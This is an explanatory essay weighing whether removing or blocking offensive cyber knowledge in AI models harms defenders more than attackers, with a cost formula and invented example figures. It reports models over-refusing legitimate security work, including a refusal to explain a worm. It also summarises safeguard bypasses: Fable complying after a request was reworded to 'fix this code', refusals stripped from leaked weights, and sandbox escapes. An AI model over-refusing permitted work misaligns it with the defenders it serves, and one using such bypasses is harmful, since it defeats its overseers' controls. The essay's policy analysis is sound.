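# Does removing offensive cyber knowledge from AI models weaken defenders more than attackers?

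## What it means to remove offensive cyber knowledge from a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from very large collections of text and program code. From this material they pick up offensive cyber knowledge, which is the knowledge needed to break into computer systems, including how to find flaws, write attack code and move through a network. The companies that develop the leading models consider this knowledge dangerous in the wrong hands and restrict it. Some of their methods leave a model without the knowledge, while others only stop the model from using knowledge it still has.

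Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) accepts that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same techniques, and that no safeguard could rule out misuse without severely hampering defence. Critics of restricting models argue that this weakens defenders more than attackers, because attackers can turn to other models. Their opponents reply that many would-be attackers have no real substitute and lose the most. A third group would remove the most dangerous skills from general models and give vetted defenders access to stronger models.

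### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. React2Shell, a vulnerability from late 2025, followed a fairly typical course from discovery to repair. React is a popular software library for building websites, and parts of it run on the website's server. The flaw was in how the server decoded incoming data, and it let a stranger with no password run commands on the server by sending a specially made web request (React, 2025). It scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale.

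Lachlan Davidson found the flaw while acting as a vulnerability researcher, someone who looks for unknown flaws in software, usually so that its makers can fix them. Criminal groups and intelligence services search in much the same way but keep what they find to themselves.

A suspected flaw is of little use until someone has a proof of concept, a minimal input or program showing that the vulnerability is real and that an attacker can reach it. Software maintainers use it to tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake. It is also a large part of what an attacker needs, so Davidson and a collaborator agreed to share every proof of concept with each other and to give nobody else any information that would help to build one, according to the collaborator's account on sylvie.fyi. They then deleted their earlier messages about the flaw from the chat server.

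An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running commands or stealing data. The work needed to write one varies widely. If a flaw only crashes a program, an expert may need weeks to turn the crash into control of the machine. React2Shell needed much less work because the flaw itself let an outsider run commands. Attackers write exploits to break into systems, while penetration testers, whom organisations pay to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, use them to prove which machines an intruder could take over.

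Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, the company where React began, on 29 November 2025. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day, and a fix was ready by 1 December. The React team tested the fix with hosting companies while those companies put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team published the patch and announced the vulnerability.

From then on, attackers and defenders had the same public information, and anyone could compare the patched code with the old code. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and attempted exploitation within hours, some of it from infrastructure the company associates with Asian threat groups. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that many supposed proofs of concept worked only if a site's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, and that a defender who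 tested with one of them might wrongly conclude that a site was safe. A genuine proof of concept began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement. Defenders meanwhile had scanners that could find unpatched sites, though these also flagged some sites that a hosting company already protected.

When a patch comes too late, incident responders establish what the intruder did, remove the intruder and restore the system. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response centre, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs one such case. On 5 December an intruder installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's machine to earn cryptocurrency. Over the next two days several other attackers added back doors and remote-control tools to the same server, and more than 100 internet addresses sent it requests that looked like attempts to exploit the React2Shell flaw.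 The owner learned of the attacks on the evening of 7 December, when a user reported that someone had defaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch. By then the patch alone would not have removed the back doors, so JPCERT/CC advises owners to check for intruders as well as update.

These steps do not always happen in the same order. Theori, a security company, used an AI tool to find a flaw in the Linux operating system that became known as Copy Fail. According to a security notice from UCLA (2026), Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, a fix was added to the Linux source code on 1 April, the flaw was made public on 29 April, and attacks were reported by the following day. In this case the exploit came from the defenders' side, since Theori published one with its announcement. Within five days hundreds more had appeared, most of them apparently AI-made copies,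 a researcher told CyberScoop for *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. With PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP language that runs WordPress and many other websites, attackers acted before the fix was released on 21 October 2026. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that technical details leaked before then. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before defenders had a patch to install.

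### Ways to limit a model

Removing offensive cyber knowledge means leaving a model without the skill to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can begin before training by using software to filter out documents, or parts of documents, on the unwanted subject. Most leading laboratories do this in some basic form, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that the collections of training data are so large that developers can hardly be sure of catching everything. They add that strong coding ability is both commercially valuable and useful for attacks, so a developer cannot simply discard whatever might help an attacker.

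After the initial training on text, developers usually train a model further on tasks with a measurable result, such as repairing a faulty program. They can leave hacking tasks out of this stage, as Anthropic did with its 2026 model Claude Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model came close to Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but stayed far behind it at exploiting them. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvement. Leaving hacking tasks out of training is therefore a weak form of removal, because the model still gains some of the skill.

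Unlearning comes last, as further training that aims to erase chosen knowledge from an existing model, for instance by training the model to predict text on the subject badly. The strict test of success is whether the resulting model matches one that never saw the material. None of the methods reviewed in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) passes this test.

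Blocking stops a model from using a skill it still has. In refusal training, a developer rewards the model for declining requests that would clearly enable abuse. The knowledge remains in the model, so a user can sometimes still extract it with the right wording.

Developers therefore add traffic filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and intervene when they detect something forbidden. The filters on Opus 5 let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. They block penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for flaws in finished programs whose source code the user does not have, which Anthropic considers more likely to be an attacker's work. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to an older model by default. The filter settings change between releases. Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, blocked 55% fewer requests in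 early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic describes that model's safeguards as no weaker than before.

Under vetted access, the developer checks who a user is and what they work on, then lifts some of the restrictions. Anthropic runs such a programme for enterprises and researchers. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, a model with stronger exploit skills, to authorised security researchers (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). Google has a model for trusted defenders, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (The Hacker News, *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a reason to move quickly: defenders have a limited time to benefit from advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities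 become widely available.

### Why removal and blocking differ

A developer can lift a block for some users and keep it for everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which its system card describes as two configurations of a single model. Both have the offensive cyber skill, but Fable 5, which is available to the public, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

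That arrangement depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the traffic filter, which is a separate program on the developer's machines. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a modest amount of further training can remove it. The same holds for an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. The developer can't filter that model's traffic or check who uses it.

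Removal, unlike blocking, cannot be lifted for defenders. If a model never learned to write exploits, no setting will make it write them for a hospital's security team, and the developer would have to build a second model that has the skill. But the gap remains when the weights leak or the developer publishes them, until someone trains the model on what is missing. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which experimented with medical knowledge, notes that further training quickly reverses unlearning but takes longer to overcome filtering. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, but if it only stops the model from expressing that knowledge, it offers little more protection than blocking against someone who steals the weights.

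Most of the evidence concerns defenders whose requests were blocked, and their experience is an uncertain guide to the effects of removal. A filter can stop harmless work because the wording resembles an attack, and a model without exploit skills might have done that work well. But a defender facing a block can rephrase the request or apply for vetted access, and neither helps when the model lacks the skill. Removal could therefore hurt defenders more or less than blocking does.

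### What it means to lose more

To say that defenders lose more than attackers is to compare two quantities, so it helps to define them. Let F be the value of the full model to a group, R the value of the restricted model, A the value of the best alternative and C the cost of switching to it. The group will use whichever option leaves it better off, and its loss is what it had before minus that:

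Loss = F − max(R, A − C)

The alternative might be another company's model, an open-weight model, an older tool or a human expert. The cost of switching covers money, time and getting any permission a group needs to use the alternative. The table applies the formula to three groups, and all its numbers are invented.

| Group | F | R | A | C | A − C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responder in the middle of an incident | 10 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
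| Criminal group already running an alternative | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Novice attacker unable to run an alternative | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The responder and the criminal group get the same value from every model in the table, and without any alternative each would lose 7. The responder loses more than the criminals only because switching is harder in the middle of an emergency, when the employer may not have approved another model and there is no time to set one up. A responder who had prepared an alternative beforehand, and so lost 1 from the switch itself, would lose 3 in total, the same as the criminals. The novice has a usable alternative but lacks the skills to get it working, and so loses as much as the responder.

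Researchers who study misuse often measure uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with a model than with the best alternative (F − A). Uplift leaves out the loss from switching to that alternative, which is most of the novice's total loss.

Removal and blocking change different terms of the formula. If the model is blocked and the responder already has vetted access, the responder's R rises from 3 to 10 and the loss disappears. Removing the knowledge instead would leave R at 3 for everybody, including the responder. If the weights of a blocked model leak, the criminal group can strip the refusals and gains an alternative worth 10. With a switching cost of 1, its loss falls from 3 to 1. If the leaked model lacks the knowledge, it is worth about 3 to the group and the group's loss stays at 3 until someone retrains the model.

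Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends on the loss per member, the size of each group, and how much good or harm its members do with what the model gives them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 responders each lose five points of value, and that each point lost means one less point of good for society. The restriction then removes 5,000 points of good. If 100 criminal groups each lose three points of value and would have done ten points of harm with each, the restriction prevents 3,000 points of harm. If 3,000 novices each lose five points and would have done a tenth of a point of harm with each, it prevents another 1,500. The restriction then does slightly more harm than good, 5,000 points against 4,500. If each novice would have done twice as much harm, the total prevented rises to 6,000 and the restriction does more good than harm. Tests of a model can help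 to estimate F and R, but the number of novices and the damage they would do have to be estimated from evidence about attackers.

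## The argument that defenders lose more

Many security professionals believe that restrictions on AI models hold back defenders more than attackers. In June 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter concerned a government ban, but others use much the same reasoning against the limits that developers set themselves. It has four premises:

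1. Defenders and attackers need the same knowledge.
2. Attackers can use any model they can get, while law, contracts and company policy limit what defenders can use.
3. Defenders work against the clock, so a refusal costs them more.
4. Small teams have the least to fall back on and lose the most.

Most people who make this argument object to blocking. A few also say that removal would harm defenders, a stronger claim that needs its own support. Nearly all of them work for companies that sell security products or advice, so they know the work firsthand but also have a commercial interest in unrestricted models.

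### Shared knowledge, unequal freedom

Jaya Baloo is chief operating officer and security chief at Aisle, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, a June 2026 interview, Baloo argues that the ability that lets a model help with an exploit also lets it help with vulnerability research, repairs, code review and the hunt for intruders. A security team has to decide which problems to deal with first, and it can't judge how serious a problem is without knowing what an attacker could do with it. Stamos makes the same point about proofs of concept in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

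Stamos said that Fable could produce proofs of concept, but that only Anthropic's Mythos models could turn them into complete attacks that run without human help. The overlap between what attackers and defenders do is therefore strongest in finding and confirming flaws. The critics have said less about why an ordinary defender would need to build complete attacks.

David Bianco, a security researcher at Cisco, writes in *The safety penalty* (August 2026), for the company's threat research group, Cisco Talos, that attackers do not have to trick a well-guarded model because they can pick a capable open-weight model that seldom refuses. Defenders first need their employers' approval. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security vendor Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers*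 (2026) lists procurement rules, compliance obligations and terms of service among the constraints on a company's security staff that do not constrain criminals.

Some defenders can switch to another model more easily than others. A bank's analyst may need several departments to approve a new model, but an independent vulnerability researcher can download one as easily as a criminal can.

### Time and staff

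Bianco's "safety penalty" is the friction created when safeguards meant for the general public hinder legitimate security work. If a model refuses to decode a disguised piece of malware, the analyst must do it by hand, perhaps while the intruder is still in the network. Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had to switch models during an incident after a refusal. In a later newsletter for Cisco Talos, Bianco adds that a refusal can halt an investigation handled by AI agents until a person steps in.

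Bianco does not think that defenders are naturally the weaker side, because they need to detect an intruder only once, at any step of the intrusion. Delay reduces this advantage, since the intruder may finish before anyone acts on the detection. Attackers sometimes have to hurry too, as they did in the hours after the React2Shell announcement. But an attacker usually chooses when to begin and can have a working model ready, while a defender learns of the emergency when it is already under way.

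Baloo expects small organisations to suffer most. Large companies and well-funded agencies have the staff and money to make up for a missing tool, whereas a small company or public body might have used AI to provide skills it can't hire. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and then co-founded Abundant Security, told ChinaTalk that some financial firms have hundreds of people working on security, while a regional hospital network may have one IT worker and a colleague who has picked up some security. Baloo points out that small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so their losses can spread.

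It is less clear that these teams would use the restricted skills themselves. Two hospital IT workers probably seldom need an exploit, and would be affected mainly through the contractors and security products they rely on.

### From blocking to removal

Baloo, Bianco, CSO Online and Saxe all write about blocking. Saxe's essay, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, also criticises government bans. Some of the remedies they propose would not help if the knowledge were removed. CSO Online proposes that developers verify security professionals and let them declare what they are working on. Bianco accepts that models need safeguards but wants each organisation to control its own safeguards and be able to suspend them when necessary.

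Anthropic showed Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, the report on how Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes her account from The Atlantic, in which Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and some manual steps followed. On the Luta Security website, Moussouris argues that nobody could remove this capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, though her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities.

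Her argument is convincing for the skills involved in that case. A model has to recognise a flaw before it can repair it, and the most direct test of a repair is to try the input that used to trigger the flaw, which is close to a proof of concept. But it doesn't follow that a model must also be able to take control of a machine or move through a network unnoticed. A developer might remove those skills and leave the ability to repair flaws largely intact, if the two can be separated.

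Anthropic experimented with ways to selectively reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. After the June restrictions, security experts told Axios they worried that companies afraid of punishment would remove abilities that defenders already use.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in making the case for attack skills, arguing that developers should train models specifically to attack. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations until now, because a tailored attack took too much work to be worth aiming at a minor target. They argue that AI agents make such attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of targets and still profit if most fail. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand brings in $5,000, an attacker would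 make $4,000 from a thousand attempts. Existing tools for detecting vulnerabilities do not reliably predict how attacks will happen, so Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders find out by running attacking agents against copies of their own systems.

Zhuo and colleagues object to removal mainly on the grounds that it doesn't work. Filtering the training data leaves a model's general reasoning and coding ability in place, and the model can use these to work out attacks it never read about. An agent can also look up whatever is missing. If they are right, filtering does little to stop attackers, but it also takes little away from defenders, who can recover the missing knowledge in the same ways.

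They propose confining attacking agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems, rather than giving them to every defender. They would use the results to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those widely. The plan assumes that a model can be good at defence without being able to attack, which is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's claim.

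Zhuo and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal:

- **Training would be difficult.** Good data on real attacks is scarce, and models are unused to specialist security tools. They accept this, and also that it would be hard to keep the finished skills among authorised researchers, for which they suggest strict access controls.
- **Attackers may not adopt unreliable AI agents.** They reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were unreliable at first too and still paid off, and that automating even part of an attack changes its cost.
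- **AI progress may stall.** They call it risky to plan on that. Progress has in fact continued: Mozilla later used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Scientific American reports.

The paper does not address the most important objection here, that some attackers have no good substitute for a restricted model. Its argument is about technically sophisticated criminals who are short of labour. They can probably retrain an open-weight model, but beginners may not be able to, and the paper gives little reason to think that restrictions would fail against beginners.

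### What the argument still needs

Even if all four premises are true, attackers having alternatives does not show that defenders lose more, because defenders may have the same alternatives. Baloo says that open-weight models give defenders powerful capabilities on their own terms. The same problem affects the letter that Stamos organised. According to Axios, it said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed the government, and also that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Both claims can be true, because the ban withdrew whole models, not just one skill. But if other models can write the same proofs of concept, removing only that skill from Fable would have done defenders little harm.

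A group that switches to an alternative loses F − A + C, where F − A is the full model's advantage over the alternative and C is the burden of switching. If F − A and C are the same for both sides, both lose the same amount, however good the alternative is. The argument that defenders lose more is therefore missing a premise, that either switching burdens them more or they benefit more from the full model's advantage.

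Bianco makes the best case that switching models is harder for defenders than for attackers. A security team that wants to run its own model may wait months for the hardware and needs specialists whom most teams do not employ. It can rent capacity from a service that adds no filters, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared servers can have filters. Bianco also suggests a gateway, a program that detects when the main model refuses a request and passes it to a smaller model the team controls. Cisco has a stake in this advice because Bianco has appeared on its podcast Talos Takes as a member of Cisco Foundation AI, which builds models for security work.

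Hardware prices can't explain much of the difference between attackers and defenders. Saxe told ChinaTalk that an attacker could run a model close to the frontier on equipment that fits in a bedroom, and a defender can buy the same equipment. Approval, expertise and timing matter more, and a team can deal with some of these in advance. If it already runs a gateway that sends refused requests to another model, a refusal causes only a short delay. The argument that it is harder for defenders to switch models is therefore strongest for teams that a restriction takes by surprise and for those too small to prepare. A gateway may not help when a skill has been removed from a model, because the model may give a poor answer instead of a refusal that the gateway can detect.

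Saxe argues that defenders benefit more than attackers from the same knowledge. Attackers can generally break into a network when they want to, so finding new flaws helps them little. Defenders have years of unfixed problems and too few people to work on them, and AI could do much of that work. Saxe told ChinaTalk that defenders had been using AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still relied mostly on known flaws and on deceiving people.

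This evidence is early. Saxe concedes that criminal groups may simply be slow to adopt AI, and advises policymakers to prepare for attackers suddenly having large numbers of AI agents. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to help attackers more than defenders unless defenders build attacking agents of their own. The backlog is also mostly a reason to keep models' skills in finding and fixing flaws. Baloo says that the field has too few people to deal with the problems it already knows about, and that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers. Such teams need more help with repairs than with exploits, although knowing which flaws an attacker could really use would help them decide what to fix first.

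It is also hard to defend both additions in their strongest form. Bianco writes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with the leading models. If so, F − A is small for everybody, and a defender who switches loses mainly time and money. If the gap is still wide, defenders could lose a great deal of capability, but so could attackers, who would not easily find something just as good.

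## The argument that attackers lose more

The opposing argument focuses on people who want to attack computers but don't know how. Breaking into a well-kept system used to take years of practice, and a strong model can supply much of what practice teaches. Skilled criminals can manage without the model, but the far larger number of unskilled people can't, and the alternative models are weaker, harder to use or not yet available. Defenders, by contrast, have source code, logs and employers who can vouch for them. A developer also can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them.

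Most of this argument comes from AI developers, who use it mainly to justify blocking. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes unlearning and similar removal methods as largely experimental and little used against cyberattacks. Developers know their own models better than outsiders do, but they also have products to sell. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, notes that some observers see Anthropic's emphasis on danger as a way to advertise its models' power.

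### Skill without training

When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic argued that models of this class could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. These models can find and exploit flaws and handle other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network. Anthropic later wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

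The Frontier Model Forum says its members largely agree on two warning signs: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that carries out a whole attack without human help. A model meets the first when its advice meaningfully reduces the expertise, time or resources that a low-skilled attacker needs. The Forum concedes that nobody has defined how much help counts as significant, so each company decides for itself.

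The companies also differ in which attackers they consider. Microsoft's "high" risk level concerns attackers of low to medium skill, while Amazon's threshold concerns someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work. The Forum says these policies generally neglect highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. It does not settle whether small gains for many novices matter as much as a large gain for one capable group.

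The claim that attackers lose more is easiest to defend for novices, who have no skill of their own. Anthropic does worry about experts, though. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, gives the highest capability scores to those that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts.

### Alternatives and delay

Withholding a skill from one model achieves little if another model can do the same job. Anthropic therefore tries to block Fable from searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It wants to allow searches for those the other models can find, so that defenders have a chance to fix them.

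Its draft scale treats danger as relative in the same way. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to that flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

A restriction therefore loses its value as other models catch up, and Anthropic expects them to. The trade publication IDM quotes the company as saying that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner." The case for restricting a model anyway is that delay helps defenders. *Behold Mythos!* calls it reasonable to keep the full model for selected partners and offer the public a guarded version while security teams prepare. Delay prevents some attacks in the meantime, but it has a lasting effect only if security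 teams find time to patch holes, which then stay closed when attackers get better tools.

### What defenders can do instead

Much defensive work needs no exploit. Anthropic designed Fable's filters to allow patching, log analysis, incident response and malware analysis. The owner of a system also has advantages over an outsider. It can give a model the source code, check its own logs to see what an intruder did, and test a fix on a copy of the system. These advantages are limited, because attackers can read open-source code too, and most organisations run a lot of bought software whose source code they never see.

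The only uses for which Anthropic explicitly says attackers gain "far more" than defenders are those it prohibits, including ransomware, tools for destroying data, hiding from security software and secretly controlling hijacked machines. But it concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading detection.

It places penetration testing, exploit writing and movement through a network in a separate category, "high-risk dual use", and describes them as part of security professionals' daily work. Whether they are legitimate depends on who does them and with whose permission. That is a reason to check users, but it does not show that the skills favour attackers, and removing them from a model would take them from defenders as well as attackers.

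User verification has begun to give defenders another way to get access. Under the October 2026 rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual can apply for the lowest tier with a government-issued ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That tier covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Only organisations can apply for access for penetration testing and exploit development, and their applications take two weeks or more. The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may be unable to meet strict vetting requirements, so verification may be least useful to the teams with the fewest other options.

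Fable's safeguards could affect security analysts much more often than the average user. Anthropic says that at launch the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, then answered instead. That figure is an average across everyone who used Fable, most of whom presumably never work on security. Anthropic also sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

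### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. Reflection AI faced that prospect in 2026 with Beam, its first open-weight model. The safety chapter of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers cyber offence alongside biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

If a developer leaves a skill out of an open-weight model and later finds that it was harmless, it can include the skill in the next release, but it can't take back a dangerous skill once the weights are public. This is a good argument for caution, and for removing knowledge rather than only training the model to refuse, since anyone with the weights can strip out refusals. It doesn't show that attackers gain more than defenders from a release. Defenders also keep the models they download, so if a release helps them more than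 it helps attackers, its permanence is an advantage.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 three days after launching it. The company received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

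In the letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was the Amazon researchers' report on how to get past Fable's safeguards.

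The order relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, questions whether either supports the order, because the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

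On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

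The order banned whole models, so it hurt defenders too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The order also doesn't fit the argument about novices, because it was aimed at foreign intelligence services. They have experts and money, so they depend less on one company's model than almost any other attacker does.

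The episode led to a direct test of whether other models lag behind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all found the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it badly wanted its models back online. If the result is right, keeping Fable from attackers did not reduce what they could do on these particular tasks.

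The Amazon technique provides little evidence about harder skills because, by Anthropic's account, it never reached the ones that set Mythos apart. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Mythos Preview as the first model to break consistently through the sandboxes that browsers and operating systems use to contain hostile code. According to the company, other leading models failed at this when Mythos Preview appeared.

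### Saxe's objection

Saxe, who called the ban disastrous, denies that a shortage of unknown flaws was holding attackers back. If it had been, AI should by now have caused a surge in successful break-ins, but Saxe saw none. Many intrusions go unnoticed, but a large increase should still be visible because intruders who stay in a network long enough to achieve anything are occasionally seen.

Saxe thinks defenders lose more. Turning a model into a reliable tool for finding and fixing problems takes a lot of experimentation, and Saxe wants security engineers, open-source enthusiasts and graduate students to take part. Guardrails that send security questions to a weaker model shut many of them out. Saxe would accept locking down a model if the evidence ever supported it.

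This is a strong reply to the fear that established attackers will profit from a larger supply of flaws. It is a weaker reply to the argument about novices, because restrictions are not meant to stop people who can already break in at will. The absence of a surge is also poor evidence about the strongest models, because they were already restricted when Saxe made the observation. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a limited group in April and put Fable behind heavy filters in June. The absence of a surge is better evidence about the weaker models that anyone could use, and it supports leaving those models' skills alone.

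### How much a novice loses

A novice loses a lot only if the full model would have helped and nothing else would have helped nearly as much. In the invented example from the first section, the novice lost 5, of which 4 was the effort of switching to the alternative. If the alternative became as good as the full model, the loss would fall only to 4, because the alternative would still be hard to set up. If the alternative instead stayed the same but someone offered it as a ready-made service, cutting the switching effort to 1, the loss would fall to 2.

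In the same example, the criminal group avoids most of its loss if other models catch up in quality, as it did when the weights leaked. A model's lead over others therefore matters most against skilled attackers, while novices are held back mainly by the difficulty of using other models. The argument about novices can still hold if the gap narrows, but it fails if unfiltered models become easy to use.

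A published jailbreak could have the same effect. Finding one takes skill, but copying it may take very little, which is why Anthropic rates jailbreaks as more severe if they are easy to obtain and easy to turn into an attack. Before Fable's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful skills, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks someone will probably succeed eventually, but even then a jailbreak couldn't unlock a skill that had been removed from the model.

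It is also unclear how much the full model would help a novice. Someone who can't tell a working exploit from one that only looks right may get little out of either the full or the restricted model, in which case the restriction would burden defenders without stopping anyone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends controlled trials that compare people using a model with people using existing tools, but its report contains no measurements of its own. The answer also changes as models improve, because a system that can plan an attack, carry it out and correct its own errors requires almost no skill from its user. The more of this work a model can do alone, the more a novice loses when a developer withholds that capability.

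## The argument for partial removal with fuller access for vetted defenders

Supporters of a middle position accept that a model able to carry out an attack by itself would greatly help a novice, and that penetration testers and incident responders need some of the same skill for their jobs. They would let everyone use AI to find and patch flaws, withhold exploitation skills from the general public, and give a fuller model to professionals whose identity and work the developer has checked. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the premise that powerful cyber tools should be widely available to defenders, but that how much each user gets "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

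A penetration tester and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words, so a filter that uses only the request must either allow both or block both. An identity check supplies information that the request lacks. Supporters of vetting also argue that limiting exploits to vetted users would take little from the public, because most people who write software with AI want their bugs fixed and never need an exploit. That assumes a model can be good at fixing software without being good at attacking it, which is still disputed.

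In practice, the public gets less access than the principle implies. Anthropic lets all users review code, patch known problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort security alerts, but warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work." AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain how a worm that targeted Claude Code itself steals login tokens. Claude Code refused, and the refusal message linked to Anthropic's vetting programme.

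### Why one model must keep the skill

Developers can give vetted defenders access to an offensive cyber skill only if some model still has it. They must therefore either keep the skill in one model and block it for everyone except vetted defenders, or remove it from the public model and give vetted defenders a second model that has it.

If a developer keeps two models, an attacker who jailbreaks or steals the public one would gain little. But the developer has to build, test and guard the second model, and the dangerous weights still exist. A single model with its offensive skill blocked costs less to run, but anyone who gets past the block has the full skill.

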